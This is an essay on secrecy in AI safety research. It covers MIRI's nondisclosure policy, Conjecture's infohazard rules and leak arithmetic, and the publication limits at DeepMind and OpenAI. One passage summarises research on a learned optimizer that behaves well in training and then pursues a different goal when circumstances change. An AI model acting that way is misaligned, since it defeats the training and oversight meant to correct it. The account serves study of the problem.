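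The software delays MIRI reported in 2018 may mean that it carried out the project badly, but successful software projects have delays too. In 2019 Soares complained that he was still repairing his own framework, which could mean that the subject was hard or that the theory was bad. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, an account of a later project under Soares, Kwa said he would have preferred a short weekly meeting, which Soares considered too great a burden on himself. Kwa also asked for research ideas outside the project's main direction. They settled on two, one of which was to build a system with readable workings that could resolve ambiguous pronouns. Kwa worked on them on and off for months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either. This suggests that MIRI sometimes gave researchers little supervision, but Kwa was describing a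 different project with different staff.

### What MIRI published

MIRI continued to publish other research during these years. "Embedded Agency", by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, was its largest publication of 2018 on Agent Foundations. Theories of rational choice usually treat the decision-maker as outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. Garrabrant and Demski traced several of MIRI's older problems to the fact that a real AI system is inside the world, much smaller than it, and made of parts that may work against one another. These problems included how such a system should make decisions, and how it can model a world too large to fit inside it, trust a successor, and keep its parts working towards the same end.

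"Risks from Learned Optimization" followed in 2019. Evan Hubinger, who had begun as a MIRI intern, wrote it with Garrabrant and three collaborators from outside MIRI. They considered what happens if gradient descent produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. The network may do well in training because its goal happens to agree with the training target there, then pursue something other than that target once circumstances change. This is close to the danger Soares had illustrated with evolution. MIRI helped publish a detailed analysis of the problem while keeping its own attempt at a solution private.

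In 2020 MIRI singled out two frameworks as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. A frame resembles a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell holds the world that results. The same situation can be described with several such tables, so whoever describes it chooses where to draw the boundary. Garrabrant used the tables to study when one agent counts as part of another.

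Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a framework for reasoning when the true hypothesis may not be among those considered. A standard Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. Its usual guarantees can fail if the true hypothesis is missing from the list, as it nearly always will be when the reasoner is smaller than the world. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis leave some features of the world undetermined, so that it covers a set of probability distributions. The reasoner then picks the action with the best worst-case result across that set. MIRI hoped the framework would help with a wide range of problems, including decision theory and embedded agency.

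None of this reveals much about the hidden projects. MIRI cautioned in 2020 that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". It also disclosed that most of the work in its other research programs was, like the new projects, nondisclosed by default.

Secrecy also undermined MIRI's public predictions of its own progress, which had given donors one of the few ways to compare its expectations with its results. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five areas of Agent Foundations, and he later scored the published results. They fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in the other two. For research on how an agent can model the world that contains it, for example, he had predicted a 3 (modest progress) and gave a 1 (limited progress). MIRI explained that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant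 expected, and that the scores did not measure its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not foresee what it would disclose.

Some of MIRI's staff still think highly of its public research. In a discussion of the fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee said that, in their personal opinion, the Agent Foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. An employee is not a neutral judge, but other researchers can check this opinion against the team's public work.

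### The tiling agents paper

During the hidden research, Soares came across a result on the problem of tiling agents, which MIRI had already discussed in public. A tiling agent is an AI system that can build a successor, or rewrite itself, and be confident that the new version will pursue the same goals and be just as careful about its own successors. The name refers to a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor.

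The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it designs a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will act only after proving in T that the action is safe, so the agent could approve the design if it could establish that whatever T proves is true. It cannot establish this. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P. If T could prove such a statement for every P, it would prove every P, including the false ones, and would be useless. The agent can still approve a successor that relies on a weaker system than T, but that successor would need a weaker one again, and the systems would keep getting weaker with each generation.

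In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem while working mainly on the new projects. He took this as a sign that separate strands of MIRI's research were connecting. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, but added "Or, at least, eventually" because he was not putting much time into papers. In its fundraising appeal that season, MIRI described several recent public results as relatively small compared with this paper and the one that became "Risks from Learned Optimization".

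MIRI's review of 2018, published the following spring, still listed Soares's tiling paper as forthcoming. In it, MIRI also warned readers not to confuse the paper with a result by Sam Eisenstat, who had solved a version of the problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. By then, Hubinger and his co-authors were already posting their paper in instalments. In December 2020, two years after the announcement, MIRI did not include Soares's paper in its list of write-ups and no longer promised it there. The list was a selection from a single year, so the omission does not prove that he never released the solution.

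Soares had already told the public that this result existed and that he meant to publish it. He blamed the delay on his own priorities and did not describe the result as dangerous. So for at least some time, a result MIRI considered significant went unpublished only because nobody had finished writing it up.

### Working under secrecy

Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI's secrecy is the most critical by a former employee. She left in 2017, before the formal policy, but was there when the new projects began. In her 2021 memoir, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she wrote that she had learned almost nothing about the secret projects. Researchers were supposed to discuss their work with an executive rather than ask one another about it, and they relied on the executive to recognize related projects and put people in touch. Taylor also recalled that people discouraged her from publishing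 a blog post on when AGI might arrive, because they feared that serious public discussion of the question would bring AGI closer.

Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood in some of the conversations she described. The example he discussed at length was about a plan for using advanced AI, not about the secrecy rules. She had presented the plan as something MIRI "must" do, while he remembered offering it as his best concrete idea at the time, without much confidence that it would work.

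Taylor returned to the subject that December in *Occupational Infohazards*. She argued that MIRI's security practices had hidden the information needed to judge whether those practices were necessary. She was a former insider, so her complaint extends the problem of outside judgement to MIRI's own staff. A researcher who did not know what colleagues had found had to trust the leadership's opinion that it was too dangerous to share.

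She also believed that the secrecy had contributed to a psychotic episode she had in October 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, had attributed the episode mainly to the influence of a social circle outside MIRI, but she rejected his explanation.

The discussion of Taylor's second post was heated. Soares wrote that many of her claims seemed to be "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and another commenter thought her summaries of conversations were more likely than not to misrepresent what people had meant. Taylor answered that nobody remembers events from years ago perfectly and that she could report only what people said and how she had reasonably understood it. Readers cannot settle the dispute without records of the conversations. The broad claim that MIRI became much more secretive in 2017 is better supported, because it agrees with MIRI's own announcements.

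Taylor also wrote that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and that she did not believe its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She acknowledged that disillusionment might have led her to exaggerate the change. She said she knew almost nothing about the private work, so her view of its quality was a guess based on the drop in publications. People who knew the work, such as Soares, had a strong interest in its success and were optimistic about it until shortly before they gave it up.

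Other researchers had more freedom than Taylor's account might suggest. MIRI described its management in 2019 as flat, with researchers forming their own views of what was worth doing. Demski wrote up many of his thoughts that year, and Hubinger published many posts in 2020. Both worked on topics outside the hidden projects.

### After the turn to policy

MIRI reported in its January 2024 strategy update that after 2020 it had continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale, in 2021 and 2022, while it looked for more promising plans. Its staff also wrote a good deal in those years, but MIRI described this writing as an account of their background views, such as why they thought the world was unprepared for AI systems smarter than people.

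In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy. It had concluded that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public response to ChatGPT had convinced it that governments might be willing to act. Its new priorities were to promote an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and to explain the danger to a wide audience. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI could draw on its Agent Foundations experience to develop theory useful to regulators.

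MIRI's cuts included Agent Foundations, the research program with the longest public record. In August 2024, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its new strategy and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. In December, MIRI (2024) stated that it still supported some alignment research but now focused on policymakers and the public.

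MIRI neither renewed nor withdrew nondisclosure by default in its January 2024 update. It promised to expand its research team in order to "communicate better about our results", and it described candid communication as a good default, but there it meant candor about its views on AI risk. One of its original reasons for withholding research had weakened by then. Soares had written in 2018 that the danger of helping capabilities researchers mattered less if AGI was near, and in an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

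Even if MIRI decided that the 2017 research was now safe to release, someone would have to write it up so that outsiders could follow it. Some of the researchers who could have explained the notes left in 2020.

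## Conjecture's written secrecy rules

Soares's 2018 announcement gave MIRI's reasons for secrecy but no detailed procedure for deciding who could know what. Conjecture published such a procedure on 29 July 2022, copied mostly verbatim from its internal rules for employees, interns and collaborators. Conjecture hoped that outsiders would hold it to these rules and that others would improve on them. It also thought that organizations with similar rules could talk more freely, since each would know what the other might pass on. An organization that broke such an understanding would mainly suffer damage to its reputation, which Conjecture considered a sufficient penalty in such a small field.

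### From open source to secrecy

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, had previously helped lead EleutherAI, an online research group known for its openness. He founded it in 2020 with Leo Gao and Sid Black, and Black later co-founded Conjecture with him. Their first aim was to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3. EleutherAI released several language models that anyone could download. Its February 2022 model had 20 billion parameters, and its developers believed no larger model of its kind was publicly available, though GPT-3 was much bigger.

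Leahy denied that EleutherAI ever had a policy of releasing everything. He said its members weighed the benefits and risks of each publication and would not have released a model that surpassed the best existing ones. But they worked in an open community, which limited how well they could contain information.

Leahy thought Conjecture would almost certainly discover ways to make AI more capable. A model that misunderstands what its users want is less useful to them, so progress on alignment can remove an obstacle to capabilities. He believed a default of privacy would give his staff time to think before they shared information, and he did not want to make publication as difficult as possible. Conjecture would also keep its trained models private unless it decided otherwise in a particular case, while EleutherAI would continue to work in the open.

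### What the rules covered

To show what it meant by information that could bring AGI closer, Conjecture listed five things that staff should presume hazardous if they leaked:

- code that trains neural networks faster
- a new technique for doing so
- a specific new theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture had used, built or deployed a published technique for faster training
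- the fact that Conjecture was interested in using, building or deploying one

The last two items concern techniques that are already public. In Bostrom's scheme they are attention hazards. Researchers propose more ways to speed up training than an engineer elsewhere could try, and if she learned that Conjecture had adopted one, she would know where to start. How much this matters depends on how closely other developers watch Conjecture, and they probably watch a small start-up less closely than a large laboratory.

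All five examples are about training speed. Staff had to use their own judgement about other discoveries, such as a way to get better answers from an already trained model.

Conjecture stated that it should extend the rules explicitly if it ever wanted to hide other kinds of information. The rules did not cover risks to Conjecture's reputation, so an employee could object if a manager tried to use them to hide an embarrassing result. But few colleagues could check for this, because people outside a secret project could not see its contents.

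### Lists, levels and the coordinator

Under the policy, information is secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know a secret, and some of them may work outside the company. Private information may be shared within one or more groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another alignment organization. Conjecture discouraged heavy use of this category because the boundaries of a group are often vague. Employees may share public information with anyone, though Conjecture advised discretion about how widely to advertise it.

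Each secret or private project has an access document that lists the people or groups who know about it. The document also lists any whitelisted information, meaning facts that everyone who knows the secret has agreed to share more widely. Whitelisted facts become private, so staff still can't publish them. Everything else connected with a secret project is secret, even if harmless on its own.

Conjecture applied these levels to whole projects and code repositories where it could, because a few large secrets are easier to keep track of than a hundred small ones. It accepted that this would hide more than necessary.

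Conjecture's "infohazard coordinator" knew about every secret and private project. Leahy took this role, with his co-founders Gabriel Alfour and Black next in line. The coordinator's job was to resolve doubts about what staff could share, and Conjecture also wanted whoever ran the company to know about all its research. Other employees learned only what they needed to know. They could tell colleagues that they were working on something secret but could not describe it. Some MIRI researchers remembered not being free to ask even that much under their less formal rule.

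If an outsider asked directly, employees were supposed to say that a policy prevented them from answering and explain why. But Conjecture's accompanying advice was usually to avoid implying that hazardous projects existed and to talk about other work instead. An employee could follow both instructions by changing the subject before an outsider asked directly, but the outsider would then learn very little.

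Conjecture asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and would fire anyone who intentionally leaked a secret, including senior managers. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, in a process visible to the others who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, Alfour would decide. The company promised to be lenient about mistakes so that people would report them quickly. It meant these rules to prevent accidental leaks and had separate, unpublished security rules to protect against spies.

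### One project from idea to release

Suppose Ana, a researcher at Conjecture, is working on a public project about when a language model learns to flatter its users. She notices that some parts of the network stop changing early in training and wonders whether freezing them would make training cheaper.

Conjecture advised researchers in such a case to assume that the idea was risky and discuss it privately with the project leader or the coordinator. Ana does so, and they create a separate secret project to investigate. Leahy and the new project's leader go through what information the project covers, where that information is already written down, and who knows or should know about it. Ana moves the two paragraphs she had written in a shared notebook to a restricted folder, and the one colleague she had told joins the project. The access document now lists five researchers and Leahy.

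Three months later, Ana wants help from a statistician at another organization. She has to ask the project leader and then give every member a chance to object. If anyone objects, Leahy decides. He can also veto the statistician when nobody objects, though he is supposed to do this only if he has private information that makes it a bad idea. Conjecture considered this kind of delay an advantage of the process. Ana then meets a stranger at a conference who describes almost the same method. She can listen, but she can't contribute what she knows, even if they will never meet again.

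After a year, the team finds that freezing saves almost nothing in larger networks. It has also learned when flattery develops, which other alignment researchers would like to know. Under the policy, a secret project must become private before it can become public. All five researchers and Leahy must agree to make it private. The five must then agree to publish, and a strong majority of trusted outside advisers must approve.

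Four of the researchers are in favour of publishing. The fifth objects because he thinks somebody might still find a network in which freezing works. The rules let nobody overrule him, so the findings stay inside Conjecture. Ana could propose publishing only the results about flattery, but she would need the same approvals.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture justified dividing its staff this way with a short calculation. If *n* people know the company's secrets and each has probability *p* of keeping them all, the probability that nobody leaks is *pⁿ*. For 30 people, this is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable. Conjecture concluded that secrets would leak if it shared them with the whole company. The arithmetic is correct, but Conjecture offered no evidence about how reliable its staff were.

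The calculation assumes that people keep or break secrets independently. Colleagues at a small company are unlikely to do so, because they share habits, friends and grievances. In an extreme case, there might be a 5% chance of some event that makes all 30 people talk, such as a general loss of faith in the company, and no chance of a leak otherwise. Each person would still be 95% reliable, but the chance of no leak would be 95% instead of 21%. The figure for a real company probably lies between these two. If leaks cluster, they will be rarer than Conjecture's calculation suggests, but each will involve more people.

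Dividing people into projects mainly limits the damage from a leak. Suppose the same 30 people, each 95% reliable, work in six teams of five, each with its own secret. Each secret has a 77% chance of being kept, but the chance that all six are kept is still 21%. A careless employee can reveal only one secret, except for Leahy, who knows them all.

Conjecture expected more leaks from employees whose main project was secret, whose project lasted a long time or whose trusted friends were not allowed to know about it. Many of its staff were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues and often talked about work. The company considered giving everyone some public work and assigning each secret project a trusted person who would know only its outline and could offer emotional support, but it guaranteed neither. It also advised against telling romantic partners, since everyone on a project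 would then have to wonder about everyone else's partner.

### Easier to close than to open

The same formula applies to publication. If each member of a project has a 90% chance of agreeing to publish, independently of the others, a team of five will agree unanimously 59% of the time and a team of ten only 35%. Real teams would probably agree more often, because their members can persuade one another and revisit the question later. Even so, one cautious member can block a release, and a larger team is more likely to have one.

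Outside advisers would add a smaller obstacle. Conjecture did not define a "strong majority", but if it meant three out of four advisers, each with a 90% chance of approving, they would approve 95% of the time. This would reduce the five-person team's chance of publishing from 59% to 56%. Waiting for the advisers to reply would be a greater obstacle. Conjecture was still recruiting them when it published the policy, and was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all well-known alignment researchers who had commented on the draft.

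Starting a project in secret was much simpler, since anyone could ask for it and Leahy was supposed to agree unless he could show that the matter was too complicated to accept immediately. Conjecture wanted any new project that could "conceivably" advance capabilities to begin as a secret. Yet in its examples for staff, it let them freely discuss an idea that would help alignment and had only a small chance of improving capabilities. Almost any alignment idea could conceivably advance capabilities, so whether an idea began as a secret depended on which guidance an employee followed.

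Restricting access to an existing project was harder. Whoever proposed the restriction had to justify it, partly because a sudden change could draw attention to the work. Secrecy was therefore easiest to impose at the start of a project, when researchers knew least about what they would find.

A reasonable argument for requiring unanimity is that nobody can take back a published result, and if any member could release one alone, the most optimistic member would decide for everyone. But unanimity lets the most pessimistic member decide instead. Leahy wanted to make sure staff thought before sharing information, and a single responsible decision-maker or a majority vote could have achieved that.

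### Keeping secrets out of writing

Conjecture told its staff to share secret and private information orally whenever possible. Software often saves written messages without anyone noticing, and an online document may keep a deleted passage in its editing history. Conjecture considered writing riskier than speech, though it recognized that writing is better for coordination because many people can read the same explanation.

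This preference weakens the record even for people who are allowed to know the secret. A new member has to rely on whoever has time to explain the project, and two colleagues may remember a failed experiment differently. Code would survive in a restricted repository, but it does not usually explain why a researcher expected an experiment to work or why they gave up on it. If the team later decided to publish, it would have to reconstruct the reasoning from memory.

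The rules would also make it hard to reconsider the original decision to keep a project secret. The access document had to list who knew about the project and which facts they could share, but the rules did not require a written reason for the secrecy. At the company's quarterly policy reviews, project leaders were supposed to check that these lists were accurate and useful. Anyone could propose changing a project's level, but the rules set no date for asking whether a secret still needed protection.

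### Objections from readers

The longest critical comment on the policy's LessWrong post came from someone at Lightcone, which runs the site. The commenter opposed consensus decisions in any organization that needed to act quickly, and preferred to make one person responsible for each decision. As a fallback, they suggested requiring a set number of objections to block a release. They also expected outside advisers to take months over decisions that should take days, and suggested asking them to promise an answer within a month.

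Another concern was that if nobody else knew all of Conjecture's secrets, Leahy would have no one with whom to discuss the company's whole strategy. The commenter proposed that a second person should know everything, and that the coordinator should work to deadlines, such as two days for a request to add a collaborator. Without deadlines, a busy coordinator might leave a team for months without help from someone who could have sped up its work. A second person with full knowledge would be another possible source of leaks, but by Conjecture's own formula, adding one person who is 95% reliable reduces the chance of keeping a secret by only a twentieth. That seems acceptable in exchange for a check on the chief executive.

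Another reader noticed that, under the rules, a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, even though it also becomes more likely to leak and Conjecture gains less by protecting it. The reader wanted the difficulty of release to grow more slowly with the size of the group. Someone else suggested preparing approved statements about sensitive work so that employees would not have to improvise in conversation, but the collection of statements would itself be highly sensitive.

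One critic doubted that the document was a policy. The critic was looking for a way to decide whether an idea was hazardous and why, but found only a process for handling ideas after that decision. Apart from the five examples, the decision depended on the judgement of project leaders and the coordinator, unless Conjecture had more detailed criteria that it kept secret.

This criticism is largely fair. The rules specify who has to agree to a release but not how those people should weigh a possible benefit to alignment against a possible advance in capabilities. Although a detailed list of dangerous ideas would itself have been hazardous by showing readers where to look, Conjecture could have published general questions for staff to consider, such as how much work it would take to turn a result into a better system, or whether other groups were close to finding it.

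### Calls for wider secrecy

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, used LessWrong to call for an AI infohazard policy in September 2020 and later commented on Conjecture's draft. In November 2022, after Conjecture had published its policy, Roman Leventov asked on the same site what the best current policy was. Orthogonal, a new organization working on agent foundations, linked to Conjecture's policy when it announced its launch in April 2023.

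Another writer urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. The writer argued that alignment researchers only need to succeed before capabilities researchers do, not as fast as possible, so they should keep a result private unless it helps alignment more than capabilities. The writer thought very few results would pass this test because capabilities research has many more people and much more money. Repeating an idea that is already public can also do harm by drawing attention to it, which was Conjecture's reason for the last two items on its list.

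The writer recommended sharing research only among trusted alignment researchers, but acknowledged that no infrastructure existed for this and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. The writer accepted that this would make alignment harder, but thought it would still be better than the existing situation. The argument depends on the claim that published research almost always helps capabilities more than alignment, which the writer supported with general reasoning rather than examples of such papers. Conjecture viewed sharing more favourably, holding that 99% of ideas were not solutions and were valuable only for stimulating other people's thinking.

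### What became of the policy

In November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues published *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months. They confirmed that the secrecy rules bound all employees. Many people and organizations had expressed support for the policy, but Leahy and colleagues knew of no other organization that had publicly committed to a similar one, and only one that had adopted one privately. Conjecture had hoped to make it easier for organizations to exchange sensitive information, which would require several of them to have compatible rules.

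In July, one reader had asked for a report on how the policy was working after about six months, while recognizing that it might leak information. The November review contained little of this. Leahy and his co-authors did not disclose how many projects were secret, whether any secret had later become public, or how long decisions took. Even a count of secret projects would have conflicted with the policy, under which people with no need to know should ideally not learn how many there were.

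Leahy and colleagues judged that most of Conjecture's efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, though they did not say whether this included secret projects. They also regretted spending too long polishing research before publishing it, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They planned to publish faster and accept some imperfect work, except where the information was hazardous. The written rules did not allow staff to withhold a result to protect the company's reputation, but worry about reputation had still delayed publication.

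Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, welcomed the change in a comment. He thought many small findings that would take a day to produce were worth a rough blog post. He explained that academics have a reason to hide partial results, because a rival who publishes first can make their work much harder to publish. Most people at an organization like Conjecture were not pursuing academic careers, he said, so they could be more open.

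In June 2023, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They considered its secrecy rules a fairly standard way to separate research projects, similar to those used at hedge funds or in classified research. Their main worry about the rules was Leahy's power. Because only he could see everything, employees might be unable to judge the company's strategy or notice that it was making AI more dangerous. They were unsure how serious this problem was in practice because they did not know how much of the work was secret.

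They also doubted that the policy would last. As far as they knew, Leahy or a majority of the company's owners could overturn it, and investors might push them to. Leahy had changed his mind about openness before. In 2019 he planned to release his replica of GPT-2 but was persuaded to delay, and two years later he argued that releasing large language models would help alignment research.

By then, Conjecture had moved to a new research program called cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI systems that had limited abilities and reasoned in human-like ways. The critics found the program hard to evaluate because the company withheld details under its secrecy rules. They suggested sharing the details with a few trusted researchers, which the rules already permitted.

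Conjecture's leaders replied that the assessment was unbalanced and partly out of date, and that they could not respond to its references to private conversations. They cited their detailed discussions with funders as evidence of openness and offered to debate anyone about their strategy. They did not address the criticism that Leahy alone knew all the company's secrets. A public debate would have helped outsiders question his general views, but not examine research he could not describe.

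The later version on Conjecture's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), kept the original date and most of the original rules. It omitted the names of possible outside advisers but still required their approval for publication. A passage about investigating leaks still referred readers to the list of trusted sources "above", although that list was gone. The new version also omitted a promise to write better guidelines for assigning secrecy levels after some months of experience, and it contained no such guidelines.

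In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. The published rules named successors to the coordinator but did not cover the company's closure, so they left unclear who could release its remaining secrets after the project teams disbanded.

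## What frontier laboratories keep confidential

Frontier laboratories employ many more researchers than Conjecture did and have much more that rivals would want, but they rarely explain publicly how they decide what to release. Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from employees who spoke to reporters, the companies' short replies, and gaps in the published papers.

### From finding to print

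Several people in a large company usually have to agree before a finding can be shared outside it. The first barrier is project secrecy, where managers restrict the code and test results of an upcoming model to the staff who work on it, much as Conjecture did with its access lists. A researcher on another team may never hear of a result she could have explained or corrected.

If the team writes up the result, colleagues review the draft. They check the science and may also ask whether the paper would help somebody misuse a model or build a competing one. The company's lawyers look for customers' data, other people's material, and inventions worth patenting. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent usually loses the right to one, while American law allows a year after publication to apply. Product managers also care about timing, since a paper that describes a feature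 before launch gives rivals a head start.

Even an approved paper may have to wait out an embargo, say of six months. Suppose the researchers want to present their work at NeurIPS, a large AI conference that takes submissions in May and meets in December. If they finish the paper in early November, they can submit it in May and present it in December, thirteen months after finishing it. If they finish it in December, they miss the deadline and have to find another conference or wait a year. They can shorten the delay by posting the paper online when the embargo ends, but by then the company may have replaced the model the paper describes.

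### Google DeepMind's publication rules

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built its reputation on published research. According to Sifted, it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft, Stanford or Berkeley. It already had an internal review committee, which The Next Web (2023) described as a group of machine-learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and specialists in safety, security and policy. The committee met regularly to discuss how to spread the benefits of the technology, whether to change research areas and which projects needed outside advice. These questions were mostly about how research would affect the public.

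Competition with OpenAI gave Google commercial reasons to keep research confidential. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, had told his staff to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, that spring. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the later change in DeepMind's publication policy to this merger.

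The Financial Times described DeepMind's new publication policy on 1 April 2025, after speaking to seven of the company's current and former scientists. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarizes two of the policy's rules, a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement that researchers get several approvals before publishing. The embargo applied to papers on generative AI, such as Google's Gemini models, that DeepMind considered "strategic".

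DeepMind withheld other papers altogether. ITdaily reported that these contained sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competitors. Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models because publishing it might look hostile, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research elsewhere. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year and that the new rules spared researchers from working on papers that would never get approval. The same person denied that DeepMind blocked papers on security flaws, saying it published them under a "responsible disclosure" policy, which gives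 the affected company time to fix a flaw before publication.

The two accounts of security research conflict, though both could be accurate if DeepMind usually publishes such papers but stopped one or two. The scientists spoke anonymously, and those who had left may have had grievances. But DeepMind did not deny changing its rules, and the scientists described the embargo in specific terms. Nobody outside DeepMind can say how many papers the embargo delayed or stopped.

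If nobody acts, a paper under embargo becomes free to publish after six months, whereas MIRI's 2018 policy had no end date. A requirement for several approvals instead puts the burden on the author, as nondisclosure by default does, and a paper can go unpublished because one busy manager never answers.

Almost all the reasons the scientists gave were commercial. Someone who fears faster progress towards AGI might still welcome the embargo, because it slows the spread of techniques that make models more powerful. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the laboratory would not publish the transformer papers today, and those papers probably did more for capabilities than anything MIRI wrote. This argument does not justify withholding the unflattering comparisons. A finding that Gemini is less safe than a rival model would hardly help anyone build a stronger system, and users and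 alignment researchers would want to know it.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that makes AI tools for scientists, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold as readily as it once did (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used its second version. AlphaFold is a weak example, because the reported embargo covered generative AI, and knowing a protein's shape does not help a competitor build a chatbot. Abildgaard's company also benefits from other people's published research.

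One DeepMind scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some scientists said they had left because of it. Hiring figures in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, seem consistent with this. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information, calculated that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

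Much else changed in those three years. Five current and former employees told Nolan about large offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, the most common destination, whose stated policy is to keep most capabilities research private. People who wanted above all to publish had little reason to go there unless they worked on safety.

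### Public talk about extinction

Employees also inform the public through interviews and posts, and companies try to manage these too. Staff generally need permission to speak to the press. Communications departments often ask for the right to edit a podcast before it appears, and hosts have a reason to agree because they may want to interview other employees later.

Dex Hunter-Torricke led communications at DeepMind and left in October 2025. In his first interviews since leaving the industry, he told TIME, "I only told half the story." City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings* describes an essay in which he predicted a division between people who control AI and people who lose their livelihoods to it, and complained that governments had no plan. His criticism is evidence that company messaging was too cheerful, but not that DeepMind forbade staff to mention extinction.

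In 2022, DeepMind disowned a peer-reviewed paper in which Marcus Hutter, one of its senior researchers, and colleagues at Oxford argued that AI could feasibly wipe out humanity. Vice covered the company's response in *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. Hutter was also an honorary professor in Australia. A second affiliation can let researchers publish opinions that their employer does not want to endorse.

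Other DeepMind staff have discussed extinction on the company's behalf. In the same week as the Financial Times report, DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety, whose authors included co-founder Shane Legg. Fortune (2025) observed that they did not explain how AGI might cause human extinction and spent most of the paper on ways to reduce the threat. Lila Ibrahim, a DeepMind executive who had signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk to nuclear war, told Fortune (2026) that the probability was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

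In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Rohin Shah, who heads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, disagreed with the common view among safety researchers that AI systems will probably acquire catastrophically wrong goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it. He saw no particularly compelling argument that this happens by default. So a DeepMind employee who gives no dire warning may simply not believe that one is warranted.

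Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety at DeepMind, warned in a post published in September 2026, after he resigned, that AI may "kill us all" (Wu, 2026, *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*). People still working at Anthropic said similar things that month. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who now leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

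Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just quit. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers use moderate language with the press but express fear in private. Hubinger agreed that staff sincerely hold these fears. The claim that executives soften them in public is harder to check because Coxon was reporting private conversations. If he is right, the people building these systems are more worried than the public record shows, and no publication policy would reveal this.

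### The Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. The report came out weeks later, and an AI governance expert, speaking to Fortune, called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google had explained the delay by calling the March version experimental, although the public could already use it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking international pledges on AI safety.

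Their complaint depended partly on what counts as a release. Developers normally publish a system card with a finished model, so a company can label an early version experimental, offer it to the public, and postpone the card. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card for a different reason, saying that the model was not a frontier model. In both cases the developer decided for itself whether its usual practice applied.

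### OpenAI after the charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, but it also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The charter did not give commercial advantage as a reason for secrecy.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, presented GPT-4's exam scores and discussed its risks at length, but gave no details of its size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to matter more in future. He also called the company's earlier openness a mistake. Such direct statements about motives are rare, and this one suggests that the safety argument alone might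 not have kept the details secret in 2023.

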